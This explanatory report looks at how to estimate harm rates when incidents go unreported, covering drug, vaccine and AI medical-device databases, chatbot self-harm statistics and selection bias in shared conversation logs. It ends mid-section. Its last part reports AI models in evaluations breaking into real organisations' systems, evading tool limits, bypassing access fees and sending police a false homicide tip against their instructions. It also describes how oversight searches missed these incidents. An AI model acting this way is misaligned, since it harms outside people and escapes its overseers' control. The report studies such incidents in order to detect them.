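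Reporting can be nearly complete for some events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. A bird strike tends to leave physical evidence and rarely embarrasses the pilot, which is not true of most AI failures.

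### Drug reactions, vaccines and hospital harm

Doctors and patients can report suspected drug reactions to national databases, but they leave most unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which had searched intensively for reactions in a group of patients. In the median study, 94% of the reactions found had never reached the reporting system, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

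If 94% of reactions go unreported, an analyst would multiply the number of reports by about 17 to estimate the true number of reactions. The multiplier is less than 6 if 82% go unreported, and 50 if 98% do. Serious reactions are not consistently reported at a higher rate. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% even for the serious ones.

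Later work has found the same unevenness. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national program had received reports of only 4% of them, but staff at one Australian center had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

Vaccines offer the cleanest measurement, because the US has two systems for them. Anyone can send a report to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), while the Vaccine Safety Datalink follows the medical records of a defined group of people. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) estimates the recording probability by dividing one by the other:

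recording probability = VAERS reports per dose ÷ Datalink cases per dose

Voluntary reports captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the ordinary flu vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. A hundred reports would imply about 770 cases after the first vaccine and about 130 after the second. If both vaccines were equally risky, the pandemic vaccine would produce almost six times as many reports per dose. Publicity during the pandemic may explain the gap. The share of cases reported can be uncertain even for a single vaccine. Estimates for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after the pandemic vaccine ranged from 15% to 55%.

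Hospitals do not always report patient harm, even when the law requires it. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* examined whether hospitals' own systems had captured harms that reviewers identified among hospitalized Medicare patients. The reviewers identified 299 harm events among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The hospitals' systems had missed half of them, often because staff used a narrow definition of harm. A companion report, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the captured events to federal or state authorities and reported five.

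### AI medical devices in the FDA's database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Babic, Cohen and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to this database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025).

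Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in patient samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with its table, in which the top four product categories make up only 82%. Babic and colleagues caution against concluding that the two most-reported products are bad, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often doctors and patients use each product.

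Low counts are just as hard to interpret. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports for 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. The other 95% may have worked well, or hospitals may have bought them and never switched them on, or doctors may have stopped trusting them without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues illustrate this last possibility with a hypothetical triage tool that physicians find useless and ignore, so no one has a reason to report it.

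Many of the reports that do exist have blank fields:

| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% is the paper's own percentage, though the counts it gives, 610 of 943, come to 65%.

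Some filled-in fields are wrong. The database lists two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but in both reports the family indicated that the device was not to blame. The database also lists an injury for a heart-scan product because a human analyst made a mistake.

More recent work has not solved these problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) records only whether each kind of problem has ever been reported for a device. This stops one diligent manufacturer from dominating the totals, but a device with no reports still looks the same as a device with no problems. The review *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. That is a share of reports, not of patients, and the review concludes that the literature contains no denominator-based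 estimate of AI-related harm.

### Missing reports and missing fields

A blank field needs different treatment from an absent report, because the analyst knows that the report exists, can see its other fields, and can count the missing values. Suppose that a database holds 1,000 reports, and that the field for whether the reporter was a health professional is filled in on 270 of them, with 200 marked yes. The share of reporters who were professionals is then at least 20%, if none of the 730 unknown reporters were, and at most 93%, if all of them were. An analyst could narrow this range by predicting the missing answers from the other fields, or by phoning a random sample of the 730.

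None of this works for incidents that nobody reported. They have no row in the database, so there are no other fields to predict from, and the analyst doesn't know how many there are. Even if all 1,000 reports were complete, the analyst would know exactly what share of reporters were professionals but nothing about the harms that went unreported.

Reducing one of the two problems can also make the other worse. Babic and colleagues want regulators to insist on more complete reports, which would help investigators. But a longer form takes more time, and some busy nurses would probably not start it. A regulator who looked only at the share of blank fields would see an improvement even if the number of missing reports had grown. Completeness also depends on people outside the company. In several cases, the glucose monitor's manufacturer tried to follow up, but users refused to help or never answered.

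### Finding unusual patterns without a denominator

Drug regulators have long had to work with reports alone, and disproportionality analysis is their main tool for it. The analyst checks whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Here is an invented example, about software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection:

| | Missed alarms | Other problems | All reports |
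|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis software | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other products | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Missed alarms make up 30% of the software's reports and 10% of everyone else's. Dividing one by the other gives the *proportional reporting ratio*, which is 3. The *reporting odds ratio* uses odds instead of shares:

(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (200 ÷ 1,800) = 3.9

To see whether chance could explain this, the analyst calculates the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, which is the square root of 1/30 + 1/70 + 1/200 + 1/1,800, or 0.23. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 2.5 to 6.1. Since the whole interval lies above 1, the software would count as a signal that deserves investigation.

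The method works because several unknowns cancel. Each number in the table is the product of exposure, failure rate and recording probability. The software's exposure and its manufacturer's general diligence in reporting affect the 30 and the 70 by the same factor, so they drop out of the ratio. If people everywhere are more likely to report missed alarms than other problems, that raises the 30 and the 200 by the same factor and also drops out. A reporting habit specific to this product and this problem does not cancel. For example, a newspaper story about the software's missed alarms could produce a signal on its own.

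The table still gives no failure rate, since the ratio would be 3.9 whether hospitals had used the software on 10,000 patients or 10 million. A high ratio also doesn't mean that a product is dangerous. If the manufacturer fixed most of the other problems and reports of them fell from 70 to 20, the software would be safer, but its ratio would rise to 13.5. A product that had every type of failure ten times as often as its competitors would have a ratio of 1.

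A heavily reported product in the comparison group can also hide a signal, an effect pharmacologists call *masking*. Suppose one popular monitor adds 1,000 reports to the bottom row, 800 of them about missed alarms. The sepsis software's ratio then drops from 3.9 to 0.86, although neither the software nor its reports have changed. This is a serious risk for AI devices because two products supply most of the reports. An analyst should at least repeat the calculation without those two products.

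*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists other distortions, including the Weber effect, in which reports surge after a drug's launch and then decline. Blank fields also affect results. In *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, 42% of reports lacked the patient's age. When the researchers analyzed only the complete reports, which made up 54% of the data, only 21 of their 31 signals remained.

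### Following everyone

In active monitoring, researchers define a population and then find out what happened to everyone in it, whether or not anyone complained. The FDA's Sentinel system does this for drugs and other medical products, using insurance claims and electronic health records. Insurers and health systems keep their own patients' data and run the FDA's queries on it.

For a new drug, an analyst would identify everyone who received it and count how many developed the condition of interest within a chosen period after the first dose. People who stayed healthy remain in the denominator. The analyst would make the same count for similar patients on another drug, since some people in any large group fall ill anyway.

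Reports and active monitoring work well together. In July 2021, VAERS reports suggested that Guillain-Barré syndrome was more common after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine than after the mRNA vaccines. Hanson and colleagues used the Vaccine Safety Datalink to study the same question in a population whose vaccinations were on record. Reports can also catch events too rare to be likely to appear in the monitored population. If a product harmed one patient in a million, following 100,000 patients would most likely turn up no cases.

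Active monitoring also suits AI because some failures can't be seen in any single case. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that assigns 80% to each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom are ill. The device is clearly miscalibrated, but no individual doctor would have anything to report.

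Active monitoring also misses cases. Claims data contain only recorded diagnoses, so a condition does not appear until a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who change insurers drop out of the data, and if the sickest are most likely to leave, their outcomes are missing not at random.

### Choosing a denominator for clinical AI

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three possible measures of exposure to clinical AI. The first counts model inferences, meaning any output from the system, even one that no clinician sees. The second counts AI-assisted decisions, meaning documented cases where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third counts patient encounters in which an AI system was active at any point, however minor its role.

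The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients with different warning systems, and the second system checks each patient four times as often:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 20 | 40 |
| Model inferences | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms per million inferences | 20 | 10 |
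| Harms per 1,000 decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harms per 1,000 encounters | 2 | 4 |

System B looks twice as safe per inference, equally safe per decision and half as safe per encounter. A vendor could improve the per-inference figure just by running the model more often. The per-encounter figure is the most relevant to patients, who want to know the risk of a hospital stay rather than of a single calculation. But it is crude, because it includes many encounters in which the AI hardly mattered.

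Decisions are closest to the moment when AI affects care, and Santoro thinks hospitals could count them if their record systems flagged AI recommendations, which most don't. But if a warning system misses a patient with sepsis, it makes no recommendation, so there is no decision to count. Dividing all harms by decisions would mix these missed cases with harms that followed a recommendation, and leaving out the missed cases would remove some of the worst harms.

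These rates don't show that AI caused the harm. Some of the 40 patients at the second hospital might have been harmed without any software, and its patients may have been sicker to begin with. Santoro notes that determining whether AI was the cause would require a controlled comparison with unassisted care. He also wants the denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a high rate in a small group may not be visible in an average.

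### What monitoring clinical AI would take

Hospitals would need to record which patients an AI system was used on, including those for whom it raised no alarm, and which software version was used. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 finding that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices studied had received version updates, so a rate that pools several years may not apply to the current version.

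Someone would then have to link those logs to the patients' outcomes, using a definition of harm fixed in advance. The hospital inspections show why the definition can't be left to staff on the ward. For rare harms, many hospitals would have to pool their results in a common format, as Sentinel's partners do.

Current proposals for AI reporting mostly concern the numerator, the number of reported incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says a reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who reports, and who receives the reports. The list omits how many times people used the system. Without that number, a regulator could not calculate incident rates, just as the FDA cannot calculate them from MAUDE reports alone.

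Companies and hospitals would also need a reason to hand over data that could embarrass them. Under an aviation rule described by the US Department of Transportation, airlines in approved flight-data programs must give the FAA aggregate data. In return, the FAA will not use those data to punish them, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A similar deal for clinical AI would produce more accurate rates than threats, but the public might never learn which hospital or vendor had the worst rates. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, and suggest a separate system for each.

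## Chatbot conversations: company statistics and logs that users share

Chatbot companies can count failures that nobody reports, because the conversations take place on their servers. Outsiders have to rely on the few statistics these companies publish and on conversations that users agree to share. Both sources leave out people whose conversations may well include a large share of the harmful ones.

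### From 12 database entries to 4 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that about 2.4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people, while three described safety tests and three were broad stories about the problem.

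Their estimate starts from a single statistic. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. To apply this to the whole country, the researchers needed the number of Americans using any chatbot. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from roughly 75% to 60% or slightly more. Dividing by that share gives the total for all chatbots:

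January 2024: 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 = 34 million

December 2025: 850 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.63 = 243 million

At 0.15%, that is about 50,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. The researchers based the failure rate on OpenAI's test results, assuming that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after GPT-5 was updated. The table reconstructs the estimate using linear interpolation between the known user counts and the assumption that ChatGPT's share was still 75% in January 2025.

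| | Conversations (millions) | Assumed failure rate | Failing conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 | 8% | 0.4 |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 | 33% | 4.1 |

The 33% is an average of the three assumed rates, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The 0.15% cancels out, so an error in that figure would change the number of failing conversations but not the rate. The timing of ChatGPT's growth does affect the rate, because many of the year's conversations took place after the updates. If use had been level throughout 2025, the same assumptions would give a rate of 40%.

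### Failure rates from deliberately hard tests

The failure rates are the weakest part of this estimate because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make its models fail, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* made the same mistake by presenting a 91% test score as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

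A hard test overrepresents failures, so the odds formula applies. Suppose a conversation that ChatGPT would handle badly was ten times as likely to enter the test as one it would handle well. The three failure rates in real use would then be 13%, 2.4% and 0.9%. There would be about 0.5 million failing conversations in 2024 and 0.8 million in 2025, a fifth of the original estimates. The overall failure rate would still fall by half, from 13% to 6.5%. The factor of ten is invented, but the example shows that the choice of test affects the trend much less than the level.

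OpenAI's own data give the trend some support. On its automated self-harm test, the share of responses that broke its guidelines fell from 23% to 9% between two versions of GPT-5, a 61% reduction. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real use, but it did not publish the underlying rates, so the true failure rate could have dropped from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The earlier improvement is more doubtful. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction in failures, but when clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on hard self-harm conversations, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If GPT-4o failed 60% of the time, the updated model would then fail 29% of the time, and the overall rate for 2025 would be between about 43% and 49%, depending on how the first version of GPT-5 performed. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore looks too steep, although the clinicians and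 the automated graders may have judged different conversations by different standards.

The 0.15% is uncertain too. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system catches 80% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest, then flagging 0.15% of users in total implies a true share of 0.125%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the true share is about 0.06%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for these errors.

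Other features of the figure lower the estimate. It leaves out people who only hint at their intentions, and it counts each user at most once a week, even if they have several such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues also had to apply a share from late 2025 to all of 2024. An earlier measurement may not exist, since Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm.

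### Do OpenAI's figures hold for other chatbots?

By December 2025, more than a third of chatbot users were using a chatbot other than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's rates were being used to represent them too. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* gives test results for its Claude models, and the table converts these results into failure rates.

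| Self-harm test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message showing clear risk | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| A conversation with several messages | 44% | 22% | 14% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 64% | 27% | 9% |

The older model's failure rate ranges from 3% to 64% depending on the test. Without a shared test, these results can't show whether Claude handles such conversations better or worse than ChatGPT, but they do show that a second company's models also improved. Anthropic ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on its website, so the results don't measure real use.

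The estimated failure rate declines even if companies differed fairly widely. If every other chatbot had kept failing 60% of the time in 2025, the overall rate would have fallen to 43% instead of 33%. If the others had failed only 8% of the time in both years, it would have fallen from 47% to 26%. Both calculations assume that 0.15% of every chatbot's users show signs of suicidal intent, which is questionable for companion apps such as Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues note that such apps are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users think. If their users are in distress more often, these apps account for more of the failures than their size suggests.

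OpenAI's later post *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new share. If the earlier share of 0.15% still applied, that would mean 1.35 million people a week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in hard tests on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives no starting point, so the rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A count that treats each conversation separately would also miss risks that, as the post notes, become clear only across several conversations.

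In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenage users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours on ChatGPT without a break. Time spent is a poor substitute for the share of teenagers who talk about self-harm, because short conversations can also be dangerous.

### Who is missing from company data

 

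Companies publish large samples, but size does not make up for the users they leave out. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists studies of about a million Claude conversations, a million ChatGPT conversations and 200,000 from Microsoft's Copilot. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's usage study covers only consumer accounts, not business or education ones, and excludes under-18s and anyone who is not logged in.

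Anthropic has gone further than most companies by letting outsiders design their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude read the conversations, answered the researchers' questions about each one, and grouped similar answers. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves.

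The samples described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) contained nothing from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so they could not include failures inside a company's own software. METR's sample of coding sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. People working on confidential code have more reason to refuse, and their sessions may fail more or less often than hobbyists' sessions.

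Privacy and safety filters then removed some of the results. The software dropped or merged any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a failure that occurred in 40 out of 250,000 could be missing from the results. Anthropic's staff also redacted or removed clusters describing how users got around its safeguards. Those clusters covered 4.28% of conversations in Stanford's data.

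This second gap depends on the content of the conversations, so it would bias an estimate of misuse. But Anthropic reported the gap's size, so bounds are easy to compute. If misuse in the remaining clusters makes up 1% of all conversations, the true share is between 1% and about 5.3%. Researchers can't compute such bounds for people who opted out unless they know how many there were.

Labeling can instead overstate how common problems are. Anthropic warns that Claude, when asked to name a problem in every conversation, will find one, however minor. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

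Minors are especially hard to account for. Anthropic requires Claude users to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to children. OpenAI moves users into a teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A study that excludes minors therefore loses the teenagers who are identified but still includes those who pass as adults. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists how well OpenAI detects false ages as an unknown.

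Alerts to parents would not fill the gap. In the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after the accounts are linked. The testers did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A count of alerts could therefore miss a teenager who raises one of these subjects only once.

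### Public collections of conversations

Researchers who want to read conversations themselves have mostly used two public collections. WildChat contains chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Its largest public release runs from April 2023 to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration website where visitors could choose among models. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models in them are old.

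*Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public release of WildChat contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. An analyst who used it to estimate how often chatbots produce toxic text would mostly be measuring what the filter missed. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent company reports do not mention erotic conversations.

WildChat's users also differ from the general public. They found the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) measures the difference by comparing WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot:

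| Share of conversations | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users | WildChat, light users | WildChat, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

WildChat conversations resemble those of Copilot's heavy users more than those of its light users, but even the heavy users wrote far less fiction than WildChat users did. A similar mismatch affected outside researchers working with Anthropic, who tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

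LMSYS-Chat-1M is harder to correct because it has no dates or user identifiers, as *RAW* (2026) explains. An analyst cannot tell whether a thousand conversations came from one person or many.

A newer project, the AI Observatory, combines seven collections. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it holds 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models. The combined data give a broader view than any one company's report, but every user agreed to share their conversations, so the data can't show how users who refused differ.

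### Thumbs up, thumbs down

To leave a rating, a user must have a conversation that the company stores and then choose to press a button. Unhappy users seem much more likely to press it. The example from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* implied that bad conversations drew feedback about nine and a half times as often as good ones.

There is little direct evidence on who rates sensitive conversations, but there are reasons to think ratings reflect users' annoyance better than the danger of an answer. In early results from Anthropic's pilot, the Oxford group found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and seemed satisfied when it helped. Anthropic also found that a model trained to challenge users more could seem excessive to them. Users may therefore give a thumbs-down to a safe answer and a thumbs-up to a harmful one that agrees with them.

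Suppose a companion chatbot has 100,000 conversations, of which 2,000 are harmful. In 1,500 of those, the chatbot endorses a dangerous idea and the user likes the answer. The other 500 upset the user, as do 4,900 harmless conversations. If 10% of upset users press thumbs-down and nobody else does, the company receives 540 negative ratings, 50 of them for harmful conversations. About 9% of the conversations rated negatively are therefore harmful, compared with 2% of all conversations. Yet a company that read all 540 would find none of the 1,500 harmful conversations that users liked.

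Conversations that users send in can still be useful for testing. Anthropic built its hardest self-harm test from chats that people shared through its feedback button. It used them to see whether newer models could recover when a conversation had started badly, a purpose that does not require a representative sample.

### Correcting a lopsided sample

If a sample contains too many conversations of one kind, an analyst can give the others more weight. *Post-stratification* does this with groups. The analyst divides the sample into groups, calculates the failure rate in each, and averages those rates using each group's share of the population:

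estimated rate = sum over groups of (population share × failure rate in the sample)

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives each recorded conversation a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being recorded, so a conversation with a 1 in 500 chance of being recorded counts as 500 conversations. The analyst estimates the failure rate by dividing the total weight of the failures by the total weight of all recorded conversations.

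Suppose a service hosts 2 million conversations, half about coding and half with a companion character. Users share 10,000 conversations with researchers, but 80% of these are about coding.

| | Coding | Companion | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Shared conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful among those shared | 8 (0.1%) | 40 (2%) | 48 (0.48%) |
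| Recording probability | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Weight of each conversation | 125 | 500 | |
| Weighted number of harmful conversations | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 (1.05%) |

The raw rate of 0.48% is less than half the weighted rate of 1.05%. Post-stratification also gives 1.05%, which is half of 0.1% plus half of 2%. Weighting and post-stratification always give the same result when the recording probabilities come from the same groups.

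Post-stratification requires only the size of each group among all conversations, which a company might publish. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Ten topics, three levels of activity and 20 languages make 600 groups, so a sample of 10,000 conversations would have about 17 per group on average. Inverse-probability weighting can handle more characteristics because the analyst can fit a model, such as a logistic regression, to predict whether a conversation enters the sample. Fitting the model requires the same characteristics for conversations outside the sample, and usually only the company has that data.

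Weighting also makes an estimate less precise. In the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%, mostly because only 2,000 conversations represent the companion half. If there were 20 instead, one more or one fewer harmful conversation among them would change the overall estimate by 2.5 percentage points.

To weight conversations from WildChat's light users so that their topics match those of Copilot's light users, an analyst would count each creative-writing conversation as about a sixth of a conversation and each travel conversation as more than five. Even with the topics matched, a Hugging Face visitor planning a holiday may use a chatbot differently from someone who opens Copilot in a browser.

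### When weighting fails

Both methods assume that within each group, harmful and harmless conversations are equally likely to enter the sample. This assumption could easily fail for distressed users. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Someone who hides such thoughts from everyone they know may be unwilling to donate the conversation to researchers.

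In the example, the researchers see a harmful rate of 2% among companion chats. The true rate depends on how willing users were to share the harmful ones:

| Chance of sharing a harmful companion chat, relative to a harmless one | True rate, companion chats | True rate, all chats | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.05% |
| The same | 2.0% | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Half as high | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.05% |
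| A quarter as high | 7.5% | 3.8% | 1.05% |

The sample is identical in all four rows, so the analyst cannot tell which is correct.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is entirely absent, because it divides by the group's recording probability, which is zero. Post-stratification fails too, because the sample has no failure rate for that group. Suppose minors account for a tenth of all conversations, none of theirs are in the sample, and the 1.05% is correct for everyone else. The overall rate could then be from 0.9%, if none of the minors' conversations were harmful, to 10.9%, if all of them were. If an analyst could show that the minors' rate was at most 10%, the range would narrow to between 0.9% and 1.9%.

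Analysts often assume that a group missing from their data resembles one they can observe. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, applied ChatGPT's figures to Gemini and Character.AI. The assumption may be reasonable, but analysts cannot test it by weighting the data.

A company could test whether users withhold harmful chats, without releasing any conversations itself. It could run the same classifier on all its stored companion chats and on those that users had shared, then publish both rates. If the classifier flagged 2% of the shared chats and 7.5% of all stored chats, outsiders would know that the shared collection was missing most of the harmful ones. The comparison would work only if the classifier made similar errors in both groups, and it would not cover conversations that the company never stored.

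## Searching stored transcripts for incidents nobody had noticed

A developer that stores its transcripts can look for failures months later, without waiting for a user, a victim or a journalist to report them. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases of its models breaking into other organizations' computer systems, and it found four. To estimate how many cases such a search missed, a developer has to sample the transcripts that the search skipped and test the search on known cases.

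### What Anthropic searched and what it found

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 23, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, staff had identified three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. One incident involved four runs, and the other two involved one run each.

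Nobody had noticed these incidents at the time, although the earliest dated from April. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and neither company knew that a configuration error had left the environments connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything. Routine monitoring also missed the incidents. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If that sample had been a random 1% of runs, the chance of including any of the six runs involved would have been about 6%.

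The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for it in order to publish quickly. In a follow-up report on September 9, Anthropic said the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which was the earliest of the four.

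Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and many of the tasks its models train on. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

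A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases that the company considered much less severe. Models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies.

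According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), one of the forms the model submitted was a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic found in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28. The police had not noticed the tip because the notification email went to spam.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip that Claude had sent to Philadelphia police nearly three weeks after reporting on its search of 481 million transcripts. The search may not have included the run in which the tip was sent, or Claude may have passed over it while searching for break-ins. A reviewer checking for broken instructions could also have missed it, because the model's instructions barred destructive submissions but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).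 A finding of "no other cases" always depends on what the reviewer was looking for.

The searches don't give a failure rate either. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate should count only runs that had a working internet connection, and there may have been far fewer of those. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The tasks and models differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the one-in-23,500 figure would badly mislead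 anyone who wanted to know how such a model behaves online.

### Where incidents can hide from a search

A search can miss an incident because it does not cover the transcript, because its first stage does not flag the transcript, or because nothing recorded the event.

#### Transcripts outside the search

The January incident escaped the first search in this way. The reviewer never saw the transcript, so a better reviewer would not have found the incident either. To check that a search covers all of its runs, the developer needs a separate list of them, such as billing records for computing time. If 20 of 1,000 runs picked at random from those records were absent from the search, the search would be missing about 2% of all runs. A person could then find out what the 20 had in common. In Anthropic's case, the missing transcripts were connected, and at least one contained a serious incident,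 so it would have been wrong to assume that they resembled the rest.

#### Transcripts the first stage did not flag

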